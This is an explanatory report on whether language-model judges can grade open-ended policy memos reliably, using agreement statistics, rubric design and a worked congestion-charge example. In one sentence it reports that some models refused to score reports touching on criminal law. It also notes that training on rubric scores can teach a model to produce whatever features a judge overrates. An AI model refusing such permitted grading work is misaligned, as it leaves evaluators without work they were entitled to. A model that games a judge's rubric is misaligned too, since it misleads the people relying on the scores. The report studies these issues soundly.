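# How reliably can language models judge the quality of open-ended policy analysis?

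## What policy analysis is and how a language model judges it

Policy analysis compares the options open to a government or other public body so that someone can choose among them. Robert and Zeckhauser (2011), in *The Methodology of Normative Policy Analysis*, quote David Weimer's definition of it as "the systematic comparison of alternative policies in terms of social values". It is usually written as a policy memo, which advises a decision-maker by setting out a problem, options, evidence, trade-offs and, in most cases, a recommendation. Language models now write these memos, and other language models grade them. A language model that grades texts by scoring, ranking or comparing them is called a model judge.

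Suppose a model judge gives one memo 82 out of 100 and another 74. The first memo did somewhat better on that run under that judge's instructions, but a second run or a second model might reverse the order. Even if the first memo scored higher on every rerun, it might not help a decision-maker more.

### What a memo contains

In Harvard Kennedy School's *How to Write a Policy Memo*, Lauren Brodsky tells students to start by narrowing an issue to a problem they can measure. For example, "overcrowding" becomes five students too many in each elementary classroom next year. Students then draw a grid with the policy options down the side and the criteria across the top, mark each cell plus or minus, and turn the grid into prose. The first paragraph of the memo states the problem and the proposed solution. About half the memo explains the problem, and the rest gives the analysis and recommendation.

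In an invented example, an analyst writes a 3,000-word memo advising the mayor of a mid-sized city on whether to adopt a congestion charge, a fee that drivers pay to enter the center. Traffic counters record 40,000 cars entering the center each weekday. The analyst compares four options: do nothing, charge every car $6 a day, vary the charge by the hour, or raise parking fees and add bus lanes. The analyst forecasts that the flat charge would cut entries by 15 percent and bring in $51 million a year before discounts and running costs. The memo recommends the flat charge, with a half-price rate for low-income residents.

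### Why there is no answer key

A grader can check part of this memo today by comparing the 40,000 cars with the city's traffic data and confirming that 34,000 remaining cars times $6 times 250 weekdays comes to $51 million. Nobody can check the forecast 15 percent drop in traffic until the charge has been running for a while, or at all if the mayor turns it down. Even after adoption, the city would observe only the traffic with the charge and would have to estimate what traffic would have been without it. For now, a grader can judge only whether the forecasting method is sound.

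The recommendation is also difficult to judge because it depends on values. Robert and Zeckhauser sort policy disagreements into six kinds, three about how the world works and three about what matters. All six appear in the congestion-charge memo.

| Kind of disagreement | What it concerns | In the congestion-charge memo |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which part of the world to study | Does traffic pushed onto the ring road count? |
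| Model | Which mechanisms explain behavior | Do drivers switch to buses, or just travel earlier? |
| Estimate | How large the effects are | Is the fall in entries 15 percent or 5? |
| Standing | Who counts | Do commuters from outside the city count? |
| Criteria | What counts | Does clean air belong beside speed and revenue? |
| Weights | How much each person or criterion counts | How much delay is worth how much unfairness? |

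Changing only the weights given to each criterion can reverse a recommendation. Suppose everyone agrees that the flat charge deserves 9 out of 10 for cutting traffic and 4 for fairness, while parking fees with bus lanes deserve 5 and 7. Let *w* be the share of the total weight given to traffic, which no traffic count can determine. The charge then scores 9*w* + 4(1 − *w*), the alternative scores 5*w* + 7(1 − *w*), and the charge wins whenever *w* is above 3/7, or about 0.43. A mayor who puts half the weight on traffic should therefore adopt the charge, and one who puts a third on it should choose parking fees with bus lanes.

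Grading is still possible, because a grader need not choose *w*. *What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?*, a philosophy paper, recommends stating social goals as separate premises, which gives advice of the form "if the city puts traffic first, adopt the charge". A grader can then check whether the premises are stated and whether the recommendation follows from them. Scholars dispute how cleanly facts can be separated from values. Robert and Zeckhauser report Fischer and Forester's view that values already shape an analyst's choice of data and language. Robert and Zeckhauser grant that no analysis is free of values but still ask analysts to be open about the trade-offs, and this lesser demand is enough for a grader to work with.

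Some tests of language models on policy material avoid the difficulty by supplying an answer key. *POLIS-Bench* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes policy analysis as a matter of competing perspectives and trade-offs, yet its model judge marks each answer correct or incorrect against a reference. In *PolicyLLM* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), models grade open answers from 0 to 5 by looking for key points from a reference answer, and their grades are within one point of human experts' grades 94 percent of the time. This is good evidence about grading short questions on the content of a policy, but much weaker evidence about grading memos, where a competent analyst may reject the reference answer's conclusion.

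### One judging run

*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) divides a judging run into an instruction, the content to judge and the judge's response. A run for the congestion-charge memo could go as follows.

1. **Instruction.** A program tells the model what the memo was meant to do (advise the mayor on a congestion charge) and what sort of verdict to return, here a whole number from 0 to 100.
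2. **Rubric.** The program adds written criteria with points: perhaps 20 for the definition of the problem, 25 for evidence, 25 for the comparison of options, 20 for the recommendation and 10 for clarity.
3. **Reference material.** This is optional. It might be an expert's memo on the same question, or the city's traffic data. Without the data, and without a search tool, the model has no way to confirm the 40,000 cars.
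4. **Text.** The 3,000 words of the memo go into the same input.
5. **Reasons.** The model writes an assessment, often criterion by criterion.
6. **Score.** The model writes a number, and the program extracts it from the response and stores it.

A language model normally picks each word partly at random, so the same input can produce different reasons and a different score. Chen, Dong and colleagues set this randomness to its minimum for all their runs, which reduces the variation but may not remove it. The procedure doesn't check that the score follows from the reasons. Some runs produce no score. In the tests by Chen, Dong and colleagues, references and rubrics made some inputs too long for the model, and some models refused to score reports that touched on criminal law.

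*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), a testing tool from the research institute RAND, defines a judge as a model plus a rubric. If either changes, the 82 comes from a different judge. In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), commercial models given identical rubric prompts produced divergent patterns of scores on real policy texts. Those scores measured how strongly a law bears on themes such as national security or civil rights, not how good the law is, so they show only that sharing a rubric does not make two models interchangeable.

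The run above produces a pointwise score, a score for one text on its own. In a pairwise comparison, the model reads two memos and picks the better one. In ranked judging, which researchers also call listwise, it orders a whole set. Pointwise scores are easy to collect for a thousand memos, but the model scores each memo without another to compare it with. In a pairwise comparison, the model picks a winner even when both memos are bad, and comparing every pair among 20 memos takes 190 runs. Ranking takes only one run, but all the texts must fit into it. The scientific surveys that Chen, Dong and colleagues used for ranking averaged almost 29,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) each.

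Chen, Dong and colleagues convert pointwise scores into preferences by checking which score is higher, so scores of 82 and 74 become only a preference for the first memo. For direct comparisons, they show the model each pair in both orders and average the results, because some judges favor a text for its position.

### Where model judges are in use

One main setting for model judges is benchmarks, the standardized tests that developers use to compare AI systems. Benchmarks use model judges largely because of cost. Dev and colleagues cite findings that a simple model judge with a rubric did as well as more complex methods, and was orders of magnitude faster and cheaper than non-expert human graders. Chen, Dong and colleagues cover research reports, scientific surveys and medical reviews. *Sci2Pol* (2025) is closer to the policy memo, since it tests how well models turn scientific papers into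 policy briefs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scores the briefs, and one of its criteria is actionability, meaning that the implications are concrete, tied to evidence and useful for policy.

Scores are also used in training. *EvoRubrics* (2026) uses rubric scores as rewards, so training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the judge overrates some feature of an answer, the trained model learns to produce it. *PReMISE* (2026) warns that a flaw in one rubric can spread through a benchmark, a training run or a filtering pipeline, where a judge screens texts and discards the weak ones. A ministry could screen staff drafts in the same way, but random errors would matter more there than in a benchmark. Benchmark builders average scores over hundreds of texts, so random errors tend to cancel, whereas a single draft that scores 74 against a cutoff of 75 could be rejected because of one.

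### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how little a score changes across raters (the people or models that assign scores), runs and occasions. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) interprets a value of 0.7 on one common reliability coefficient to mean that 70 percent of the variation in scores reflects true differences in quality and 30 percent is measurement error. By convention, values above 0.7 are acceptable.

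If the judge's reliability is 0.7, its scores over a large batch of memos have a standard deviation of 10 points, and true quality and error both follow a bell curve, then the best estimate of the true gap between the two memos is 0.7 × 8, or 5.6 points. The memo that scored 82 then has about a four-in-five chance of being the better one. With a reliability of 0.9, the chance rises to roughly nineteen in twenty. "Better" here means only better by whatever the judge consistently measures.

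Judges often give the same answer a different score on a repeat run. Bao and colleagues scored ten open policy answers three times each, averaging the scores of two or three judges each time. One answer kept the same score throughout, five varied by a quarter of a point and four by half a point. They call this consistent, which it is on a five-point scale, but half a point out of five equals ten points out of a hundred, more than the gap between 82 and 74. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, a judge scored 200 items per task ten times. The uncertainty in the average scores was about as large as the typical gap between neighboring models, so the benchmark's rankings can only sort models into broad tiers.

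Validity is how far a score reflects the quality it is meant to measure. A model judge can be consistent without being valid, just as a stuck thermometer gives the same reading at any temperature. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) made small edits to scientific claims and asked seven model judges whether each claim went beyond its evidence. Formatting changes, which should not affect the verdict, altered it only 3 percent of the time. Other edits removed hedges, such as by changing "may improve" to "improves", and human annotators confirmed that the edited claims went beyond the evidence. The judges changed their verdict in only 21 percent of these cases.

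These claims were short, and a memo gives a judge more context. Still, the same edit to the congestion-charge memo would change "may cut traffic by 15 percent" to "will cut traffic by 15 percent", and a mayor might well decide differently after reading the second version. Running the judge again would not expose the error, because a consistent judge would miss it again. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a comparison of 21 judges, reports a related problem, that high consistency between runs often conceals a strong preference for texts in a certain position in the prompt.

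Model judges can overrate long reports that barely address the question. Chen, Dong and colleagues describe a chemistry report of about 12,000 tokens that covered a great deal of background but gave the user's question only a few sentences. The model judge scored it 9.26, while human graders gave it 5.87. In *Evaluative Misalignment in LLM-Supported Policy Analysis*, Yang and Zhu (2026) use two cases from their own policy work to argue that high-scoring outputs can depart from the reasoning a policy task requires. They also argue that human evaluators disagree with one another, which makes human scores an imperfect standard.

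### Essays and memos

Marking student essays is the closest well-studied task to judging policy analysis. Essay markers also apply written criteria to long texts with no single right answer, and researchers have studied their disagreements for more than a century. Much of the evidence on raters' errors therefore comes from classroom and exam marking.

But policy analysis differs from a student essay in its purpose. An examiner reads an essay as a sample of the student's skill, and nobody will act on its conclusion, so a display of wide knowledge can earn credit. Judge-Lord's *Policy Memo Template* (2023) instead advises students to tell readers what they need in order to decide, and to leave out the rest of what they know. Five paragraphs on the history of road pricing might improve an essay on congestion charges but weaken a memo. Classroom memos fall somewhere in between. They share the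 purpose and structure of working memos, according to Harvard Graduate School of Education's *Policy Memos*, but tend to be shorter and less elaborate.

New Zealand's government has panels score real policy advice papers. The Policy Project's *A guide for panels assessing policy advice papers* (2025) sets out how panels, usually of three to five people, consider seventeen elements of quality and then score each paper from 1 to 5. A paper that scores 3 "could be used for decision making", and one that scores 1 creates a serious risk of a poor decision. Panel members also compare papers with one another before they settle the scores, and they may learn what the minister already knew and whether an earlier paper had diagnosed the problem. A panel could accept a congestion-charge memo that gave the problem two sentences if it knew that the mayor had received a full account of the city's traffic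 a month before. A model judge that saw only the memo would probably take points off.

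## How agreement between raters is measured, and how far experts agree

Researchers usually test a model judge by having people score the same texts and comparing the two sets of scores. How good the judge looks depends on the statistic they choose and how well the people agree with one another.

### Pass or fail

Suppose an expert and a model judge each mark the same 100 policy memos as pass or fail.

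| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Expert passes** | 80 | 8 | 88 |
| **Expert fails** | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| **Total** | 87 | 13 | 100 |

Percent agreement is the share of texts on which both raters give the same verdict, here 85 percent. If the judge assigned its 87 passes at random, the two would still agree on about 78 percent of the memos. They would both pass 0.88 × 0.87, or 76.56 percent, and both fail 0.12 × 0.13, or 1.56 percent.

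Cohen's kappa subtracts this chance agreement. If *A* is the observed agreement and *C* the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (*A* − *C*) / (1 − *C*) = (0.8500 − 0.7812) / (1 − 0.7812) ≈ 0.31

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. By a common convention, 0.31 counts as "fair". The table shows why, since the judge failed only 5 of the 12 memos that the expert failed. At that rate, a ministry that used this judge to screen drafts would let through more than half of the weak ones.

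Kappa falls when nearly all texts get the same verdict, even if the raters agree just as often. If the expert had passed 50 memos and the judge 49, with the same 15 split verdicts, agreement would still be 85 percent, but kappa would be 0.70 instead of 0.31. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa because its test sets are lopsided by design, and reports two substitutes. PABAK sets chance agreement at one half and gives 0.70 for the 100 memos above. Gwet's AC1 uses an estimate of chance agreement that stays low when one verdict dominates, and gives 0.81. All three statistics correct for chance, yet they range from 0.31 to 0.81 on the same data. The table of verdicts is more informative than any of them for deciding whether to use the judge.

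### Scores on a scale

Most judges return a score, so the size of a disagreement matters too. Plain kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as just as bad as a 1 against a 5. Quadratic weighted kappa counts each disagreement by the square of the gap:

weighted κ = 1 − (average squared gap on the same text) / (average squared gap if the scores were paired at random)

On a five-point scale, a gap of four points therefore costs sixteen times as much as a gap of one.

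Correlation measures something looser, namely whether two raters' scores rise and fall together. Pearson's correlation uses the scores themselves. Spearman's rank correlation uses only the order of the texts. If *d* is the difference between a text's two ranks, *n* is the number of texts and no texts tie, then

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

The intraclass correlation is the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between the texts. It equals *T* / (*T* + *R* + *E*), where *T* is the variance between texts, *R* is the variance between raters' average scores, and *E* is the remaining variance. Some versions leave out *R*, so a rater who is consistently harsher than the others doesn't lower the correlation.

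A hypothetical example shows how far these statistics can diverge. An expert scores a large batch of memos on a scale of 1 to 5, giving 1, 2, 3 and 4 equally often and never 5. The judge scores every memo exactly one point higher than the expert does.

| Statistic | Value | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 0% | Chance, and the size of each gap |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.23 | The size of each gap |
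| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.71 | Whether the scores ever match exactly |
| Spearman's rank correlation | 1.00 | Any constant gap, and the distance between ranks |
| Intraclass correlation (with *R*) | 0.71 | Whether the gap comes from one rater's leniency or from noise |

This judge is perfect for a benchmark builder who only wants to rank the memos, but a ministry that uses it to reject every paper scoring below 3 will pass all the papers that the expert scored 2.

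Exact agreement and correlation also differ in tests of real judges. *LLM-as-a-Judge* (Pradhan, Ortan and colleagues, 2025) compared six older models with human raters on legal search, using a four-point scale. LLaMA 2 70B gave the same score as the humans only 26 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.07, but its rank correlation with them was 0.68. Claude 3 Opus gave the same score more often, 40 percent of the time, but its rank correlation was slightly lower, at 0.64. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 models on short factual answers. The scores of 36 models correlated with the human average at 0.80 or more, but nine of those 36 failed a stricter test because their kappa with the human raters was clearly lower than the raters' kappa with one another.

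The intraclass correlation also depends on which memos are in the batch. If the variance between memos is 100 and the remaining variance is 50, the correlation is 0.67. If a ministry has already removed the worst drafts and the variance between memos falls to 25, the correlation drops to 0.33, even though the raters are no worse at grading. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) demonstrates the problem with a related coefficient, which measures whether yes-or-no criteria give consistent results. The coefficient was 0.522 for Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts and 0.523 for verdicts with no errors, so the middling value reflected a property of the texts rather than a mediocre judge.

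### An audit of 21 judges

*Reliability without Validity*, published in June 2026, is the largest comparison of raw agreement with kappa so far. Its main test, MT-Bench, has 2,391 pairs of chatbot answers, and for each pair a person chose the answer they preferred or called a tie. The 21 language models tested as judges agreed with the human verdict 79 to 85 percent of the time, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. Raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for every judge, including the newest.

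The paper attributes this gap to chance agreement, which it estimates at about one third. But by its own formula, a chance rate of one third turns 85 percent agreement into a kappa of 0.78, and the reported kappa is about 0.48. Most of the gap probably has another cause, which may be how ties are counted. The raw figure leaves out pairs that the human called a tie, while kappa seems to include them, so a judge that rarely calls ties where people do would lose points only on kappa. On RewardBench, where one answer in each pair is marked as better, the average gap was about 10 points, roughly what chance alone would produce. The advice to report kappa still holds, but evaluations of policy memos shouldn't routinely subtract 35 to 40 points from raw agreement.

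The same judge can also have very different kappas on different tests. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.49 on MT-Bench, where the labels are people's preferences, and 0.88 on JudgeBench, where the labels mark which answer is objectively correct. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.47 on MT-Bench but only 0.28 on JudgeBench, and fell from fifth place to twentieth. An agreement figure from chat answers or math problems is therefore poor evidence of how well a judge would do on memos.

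### How far experts agree

The evidence on human graders is no firmer. In the 1960s, 16 US law schools put the same one-hour essay question in their contracts exams. For *The Nature of Essay Grades in Law School*, Klein and Hart (1968) collected five answers from each school and had the professors grade all 80 on a five-point scale. The intraclass correlation was 0.58 for a single professor and 0.96 for the average of the whole panel. Klein and Hart interpreted this as good agreement. Nagl's (2026) review of legal grading, *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges*, cites the same study as evidence of disagreement and notes that the professors had no scoring guide.

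Both readings are fair, because the second number follows from the first. If a single grade has text variance *T* and error variance *E*, its reliability is *r* = *T* / (*T* + *E*). Averaging *k* grades leaves *T* alone and, provided the errors are independent, shrinks *E* to *E*/*k*. The reliability of the average is then *T* / (*T* + *E*/*k*), which rearranges into the Spearman-Brown formula:

*r*ₖ = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

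Nagl counts 17 professors. With *k* = 17 and *r* = 0.58, the formula gives 9.86 / 10.28, or 0.96. (With one professor from each of the 16 schools, it also rounds to 0.96.) So a big enough panel can be very reliable even when its individual members are not. It would take seven such professors to reach 0.90, while five would reach 0.87 and three 0.81. The last two figures give a rough idea of what a New Zealand panel of three to five could achieve if officials agreed about policy papers as well as professors agree about contracts. But members of those panels talk before they settle a score, so their errors are not independent and the formula may overstate the panels' reliability.

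German law exams give similar results. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark by Nagl and colleagues, three reviewers graded 45 case solutions without seeing one another's grades. Reliability was 0.63 for one reviewer and 0.84 for the average of three, as the Spearman-Brown formula predicts.

In *Jede Korrektur eine andere Note* ("Every Marking a Different Grade"), Hufeld (2024) recruited 23 graders to mark 15 scripts from a practice exam in administrative law at the University of Munich. Each script received 15 or 16 grades on the German scale of 0 to 18 points. The highest and lowest grades for a script differed by 6.47 points on average, even though every grader had a model solution. Hufeld estimates that only 42 percent of grades would fall within a point of the script's average.

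The 6.47-point gap between the highest and lowest grades partly reflects the number of graders, since the gap grows as more graders are added. If the grades for a script follow a bell curve, Hufeld's figures imply a standard deviation of about 1.8 points, and two graders picked at random would differ by about 2 points. That is still a large difference for a student near the pass mark. The scripts came from third-semester students, and Hufeld did not require grading experience because universities regularly hire first-time graders for such exams.

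Raters agree much more when the task has a clear correct answer. Han and colleagues' annotators, who checked short answers against a reference, reached an average kappa of 0.80 with one another. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), 16 experts rated advice on business decisions from 1 to 5 with no reference answer, and the average rank correlation between two experts was only 0.16. Management advice is probably the closest of the materials studied to a policy memo, so it would be risky to assume that policy experts agree as well as law professors do.

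### What this does to a judge's score

Low agreement between experts limits any judge's measured performance. A judge that perfectly reproduced the standard the contracts professors share still couldn't predict an individual professor's errors, so its correlation with one professor would be at most √0.58, or 0.76. Its correlation with the panel average could reach √0.96, or 0.98. A correlation of 0.70 may therefore be close to the limit when the judge is compared with one expert, but it is well below the limit for a large panel.

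This also makes it easy to overstate how well a judge agrees with experts. Studies often compare the judge with the panel's average but compare the experts with one another in pairs. The average contains far less error than one expert's ratings, so any rater will tend to agree with it more. In the study of business advice, the judge's correlation with the average of the 16 experts was well above the 0.16 correlation between individual experts, and the paper concludes that the judge tracks expert opinion more consistently than experts track each other. But the judge should have to beat a typical expert's correlation with the average of the other 15, which would be about 0.34 if the experts' ratings behave as Spearman-Brown assumes.

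Klein and Hart had two laymen grade the contracts essays, and the laymen's average correlated at 0.63 with the professors' average. A formula that used only a student's law school admission test score and the length of the essay reached 0.68. Both figures are lower than the correlation expected between one professor and the average of the others, which is about √(0.58 × 0.96), or 0.75. Comparing them with 0.58, the agreement between one professor and another, would wrongly suggest that the laymen and the formula were better judges than a professor.

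Some model judges agree with the average of several reviewers about as closely as another reviewer would. On the solutions that people wrote, *BenGER*'s judge correlated at 0.76 with the average of the three reviewers, and a fourth reviewer would be expected to reach about 0.73 by the same calculation. With so few solutions, the two figures are best treated as equal. On the 15 solutions that models wrote, the judge's correlation was only 0.64.

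In medicine, *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) compared the scores of a jury of language models and a second panel of human experts with those of the original expert panel. The jury came closer to the original panel's scores on every dimension, although the second human panel rescored only 30 cases and the jury covered 300. It is therefore quite plausible that a model judge can match a panel's average better than a single expert does. It could do so without deeper insight, just by sharing the panel's general standard and applying it more consistently.

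A safer design treats the judge as one more rater and compares it with each person in turn, as *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) does. The paper also warns against studying contested texts on their own. Selecting the texts on which people disagreed most itself lowers human agreement in the sample, which makes the judge seem to do better than people. The same illusion could appear when the paper treated a held-out human rater as the judge.

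### Error and values

All of these calculations treat disagreement as error. Diederich, French and Carlton (1961), in *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, had a large number of readers grade the same student papers and found that more than half of the variation in grades came from random error or from readers' individual preferences. Both lower agreement, but they call for different treatment. Averaging over other experts will cancel out a mistake such as misreading the traffic forecast in the congestion-charge memo, but an expert who cares more about fairness than about traffic hasn't made a mistake.

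Suppose ten experts rate the flat charge and the alternative of parking fees with bus lanes, using the marks for traffic and fairness from the earlier example. Five experts put 60 percent of the weight on traffic and the rest on fairness, which gives the charge 7.0 and the alternative 5.8. The other five put only 30 percent on traffic, which gives the charge 5.5 and the alternative 6.4. On average, the panel narrowly favors the charge, by 6.25 to 6.10, even though every member sees a clear difference between the two options. If one expert from the first group were replaced by someone who used the second group's weights, the panel would favor the alternative by 6.16 to 6.10.

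A larger panel wouldn't help, because it would only estimate the average of the two camps more precisely. A judge trained or selected to match that average would learn a compromise between them and still look very reliable.

Whole panels of raters can also hold different standards. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) used 1,600 summaries rated by both three experts and five crowdworkers. The same judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' ratings and at only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers' average ratings were reliable, and the experts predicted them no better than the judge did, so the crowdworkers were apparently measuring something else rather than rating carelessly. Likewise, if a judge of policy memos agreed with economists, we would still know little about whether it agreed with social workers or the mayor.

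Researchers can partly separate the two kinds of disagreement. When an expert grades the same memo again a month later, errors tend to change and values mostly stay the same. Researchers can also read the experts' written reasons and check whether disagreement shrinks once someone states the standard. In a study of Thai bar exam essays that Nagl reviews, three examiners' agreement was 0.36 on Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that allows for more than two raters. Agreement was 0.75 where the grading regulation was explicit, which suggests that much of their disagreement was about what the rules left open.

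The model judges in that study handled the open questions badly. Where the regulation did not address the question, 22 of 26 gave scores that matched or came close to the majority's reading, and none reproduced the minority reading, which was also defensible. Such a judge would get full marks if it were graded against a majority label. Nagl recommends accepting a set of grades as correct wherever several are defensible, and cites a finding that judges chosen for their agreement with a single forced label performed up to 31 percent worse. For a policy memo, that would mean recording each expert's score and the weights behind it before averaging.

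## How rubrics, reference texts and paired comparisons shape a score

Some of the disagreement between raters comes from their instructions. Before a judge can score a memo, someone has to decide what earns points, how many points it earns, and what the judge may see besides the memo. Each of these decisions can change the score that the same memo receives.

### Kinds of rubric

A holistic rubric describes what each score level looks like, and the judge gives the whole text one score. With an analytic rubric, the judge scores each criterion separately and adds up the scores. The 100-point rubric in the earlier example is analytic, and it is also generic because it would fit a memo on any subject. A task-specific rubric lists what a good answer to one particular question contains, such as an estimate of what a $6 charge would cost low-income drivers.

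Whoever writes a rubric also chooses a scale for each criterion. In his October 2026 review of legal grading, Nagl reports that raters agree more on yes-or-no verdicts than on finer scales, but warns that coarse labels raise agreement partly by discarding information. For example, two raters will seldom disagree about whether a memo mentions fairness, but a mayor learns little from their verdict. Nagl also recommends having a program add up the points, since language models make addition errors.

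More structure does not always make a judge more accurate. In the RAND report *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of giving a judge the same rubric. The simplest was to put the whole rubric in one prompt and ask for one score. In more elaborate versions, a model first rewrote the rubric in greater detail or split it into weighted criteria and subcriteria. They then measured the average gap between the judge's scores and experts' scores, adjusted for the length of the scale.

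On 235 argumentative essays by school students, GPT-4o had an average error of 12 percent with the whole rubric and 16 percent with the split one. GPT-4.1's error was almost the same with both. The differences were larger in a test of whether chatbots had complied with harmful requests, where GPT-4.1's error was 10 percent with the whole rubric, 24 percent with the split one and 44 percent with the rewritten one.

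Splitting the task helped some smaller models. On biology answers that had to cover up to 22 items, checking one item at a time cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 26 to 16 percent but did not reduce GPT-4.1's error. These models are now old, and a current one probably needs such help less. The essay experts had also given each essay a single holistic score, so it is unsurprising that the method closest to theirs matched them best. An analyst who wants to know which part of a memo is weak still needs separate scores.

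### A rubric for the congestion-charge memo

Suppose a ministry starts with a checklist for the part of the memo that compares the options. The passage earns one point for mentioning each of five things: the effect on traffic, the revenue, fairness to low-income drivers, the difficulty of running the scheme, and an alternative to the flat charge. One analyst writes passage A:

> The flat charge would cut traffic and raise revenue, although it could be unfair to low-income drivers. Charging by the hour would be more precise but harder to run. Parking fees and bus lanes would be fairer but slower to take effect. On balance, the city should adopt the flat charge.

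Another analyst writes passage B:

> Someone who drives in every weekday would pay $1,500 a year, which is 6 percent of a $25,000 income and 1 percent of a $150,000 income. A half-price rate would cut the poorer driver's share to 3 percent. If a fifth of the cars still entering qualified, the city would lose about $5 million of its $51 million in revenue, and more of those drivers would keep driving.

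A judge that applied this checklist perfectly would prefer passage A to passage B. Passage A gets all five points, and passage B gets three, for traffic, revenue and fairness. But passage A only mentions the trade-off, without saying how unfair the charge would be or what the city could do about it, while passage B works out both the burden and the cost of relieving it.

A rubric with levels can give more credit for the analysis.

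| Criterion | Levels | Passage A | Passage B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness (4 points) | 1: says the charge could be unfair. 2: estimates the burden on some group. 4: also follows a remedy through to its effect on revenue or traffic. | 1 | 4 |
| Options (4 points) | 1: describes other options without evidence. 2: compares some of them with evidence. 4: compares all four on the same criteria with evidence. | 1 | 0 |
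| Recommendation (2 points) | 1: recommends an option. 2: shows that the choice follows from stated priorities, whichever option it is. | 1 | 0 |
| Total (10 points) | | 3 | 4 |

Passage B now wins narrowly, but the result depends on the weights. If fairness carried 2 points and the recommendation 4, with the levels scaled to match, passage A would win by 3.5 to 2. Raters would probably also agree less often when using the levels than when using the checklist, because deciding whether a passage follows a remedy through is harder than spotting the word "unfair". That may be acceptable, since raters using the checklist would be agreeing about the wrong thing.

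### Task-specific rubrics and reference answers

Nagl concludes that a rubric written for the task does the most to raise a model judge's agreement with human graders. When Wendlinger and colleagues had models grade German criminal-law solutions without a rubric or sample solution, the correlation with human grades was close to zero. In *GradeLegal*, Al Zubaer and colleagues found that giving GPT-5 both a grading scheme and a sample solution for German exams raised its weighted kappa with the human grades from 0.31 to 0.60 in criminal law and from 0.58 to 0.91 in public law. The grading scheme helped more than the sample solution.

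However, *GradeLegal* covers only 87 scripts, and the same additions lowered GPT-5.1's agreement. Writing rubrics is also slow. In *PLawBench*, a Chinese legal benchmark, each task, including its rubric, took about three hours of expert time. Models can draft rubrics, but in the comparisons Nagl reviews, those drafts were worse than the rubrics written by experts.

A reference answer also shows the judge what the task requires, but the judge must infer which features of the answer matter. It can easily mistake one good answer for the only one. *BenGER*'s judge used a reference solution and ten general criteria. It disagreed with the human reviewers most often over presentation or over results reached by different reasoning from the reference solution's.

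Agreement between people and a judge is also limited evidence when both use the same rubric. The judge that Bao and colleagues used for policy questions gave scores that correlated at 0.87 with those of doctoral candidates in public policy, who worked from the same rubric. This is good evidence that the judge and the candidates applied the rubric alike, but it isn't evidence that the rubric gives credit for the right things.

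Adding up points can also hide a fatal error. Karp and colleagues, whose Polish study Nagl reviews, asked a language model to grade three model-written judgments from an exam for the country's public-procurement appeals board. The model had the official criteria and the correct legal analysis, and it awarded 85 to 90 points out of 100. The exam committee had given the same judgments 8 to 37 points and failed all three for fundamental errors. A policy memo could earn points for its evidence, clarity and comparison of options while recommending a charge that the city has no legal power to impose. A rubric could cap the score of any memo with such an error, but the model would still have to notice the error.

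### When a sound memo rejects the expected option

Under German law, examiners may not mark a defensible and consistently argued solution as wrong. Nagl found no case where anyone had tested whether an automatic grader accepts a sound legal answer that is argued differently from the expected one. The Thai bar exam study comes closest, but there the examiners disagreed about how to grade the same answer.

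This gap matters more for policy advice than for law exams. In the earlier example, the flat charge beats parking fees with bus lanes only if traffic carries more than 3/7 of the weight. A rubric that gives 20 points for recommending the flat charge implicitly puts the weight on traffic above 3/7. If the mayor cared more about fairness, a memo that followed the mayor's priorities would lose those 20 points. A law examiner can use statutes and past cases to list most of the defensible routes in advance, but the best part of a policy memo may be an option that nobody had considered when the rubric was written.

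The recommendation criterion in the table above gives credit for the reasoning instead of the result, which solves part of the problem. Scoring is harder when one step depends on another. Nagl gives a legal example of this that can be adapted to the memo. Suppose a rubric gives 4 points for deciding whether to charge drivers at all and 6 for designing the charge. An analyst who soundly rejects charging has no charge to design. Scoring that memo out of 10 limits it to 4 points, while scoring it out of 4 allows full marks for less work. A fairer rubric would give the 6 points for designing whichever option the memo recommends.

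The rubric should also not penalize the same mistake twice. If an analyst wrongly forecasts a 20 percent fall in traffic but correctly calculates $48 million in revenue from that forecast, the analyst should lose points only for the forecast.

Testing how a judge scores alternative recommendations would be fairly simple. Experts could write one memo recommending the flat charge and another recommending parking fees with bus lanes, confirm that the two are similarly strong, and check whether the judge gives them similar scores.

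### How *Sci2Pol* scores policy briefs

The benchmark *Sci2Pol* pairs each of 85 scientific papers with a policy brief by the same authors. Its judge uses the expert-written brief as a reference and scores a model's brief from 0 to 5 on four criteria: actionability, contextual depth, the risk of invented claims, and readability and tone.

Each section of a brief has its own rubric. For the policy problem section, the judge rates five elements, including the background and the consequences of inaction, on how important each is in the paper and how well the brief handles it. This is more flexible than a checklist because a brief can leave out an element that the paper doesn't need. The methods rubric gives more weight to clarity and a suitable level of detail than to explaining technical terms.

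The criteria are generic, and the paper and the experts' brief supply the task-specific content. That works for a brief meant to convey one paper's findings but would work less well for a memo. One criterion is whether the policy implications match the paper's main message, so a memo writer who concluded that the paper's evidence was too weak to act on would probably lose points for what might be the best advice available.

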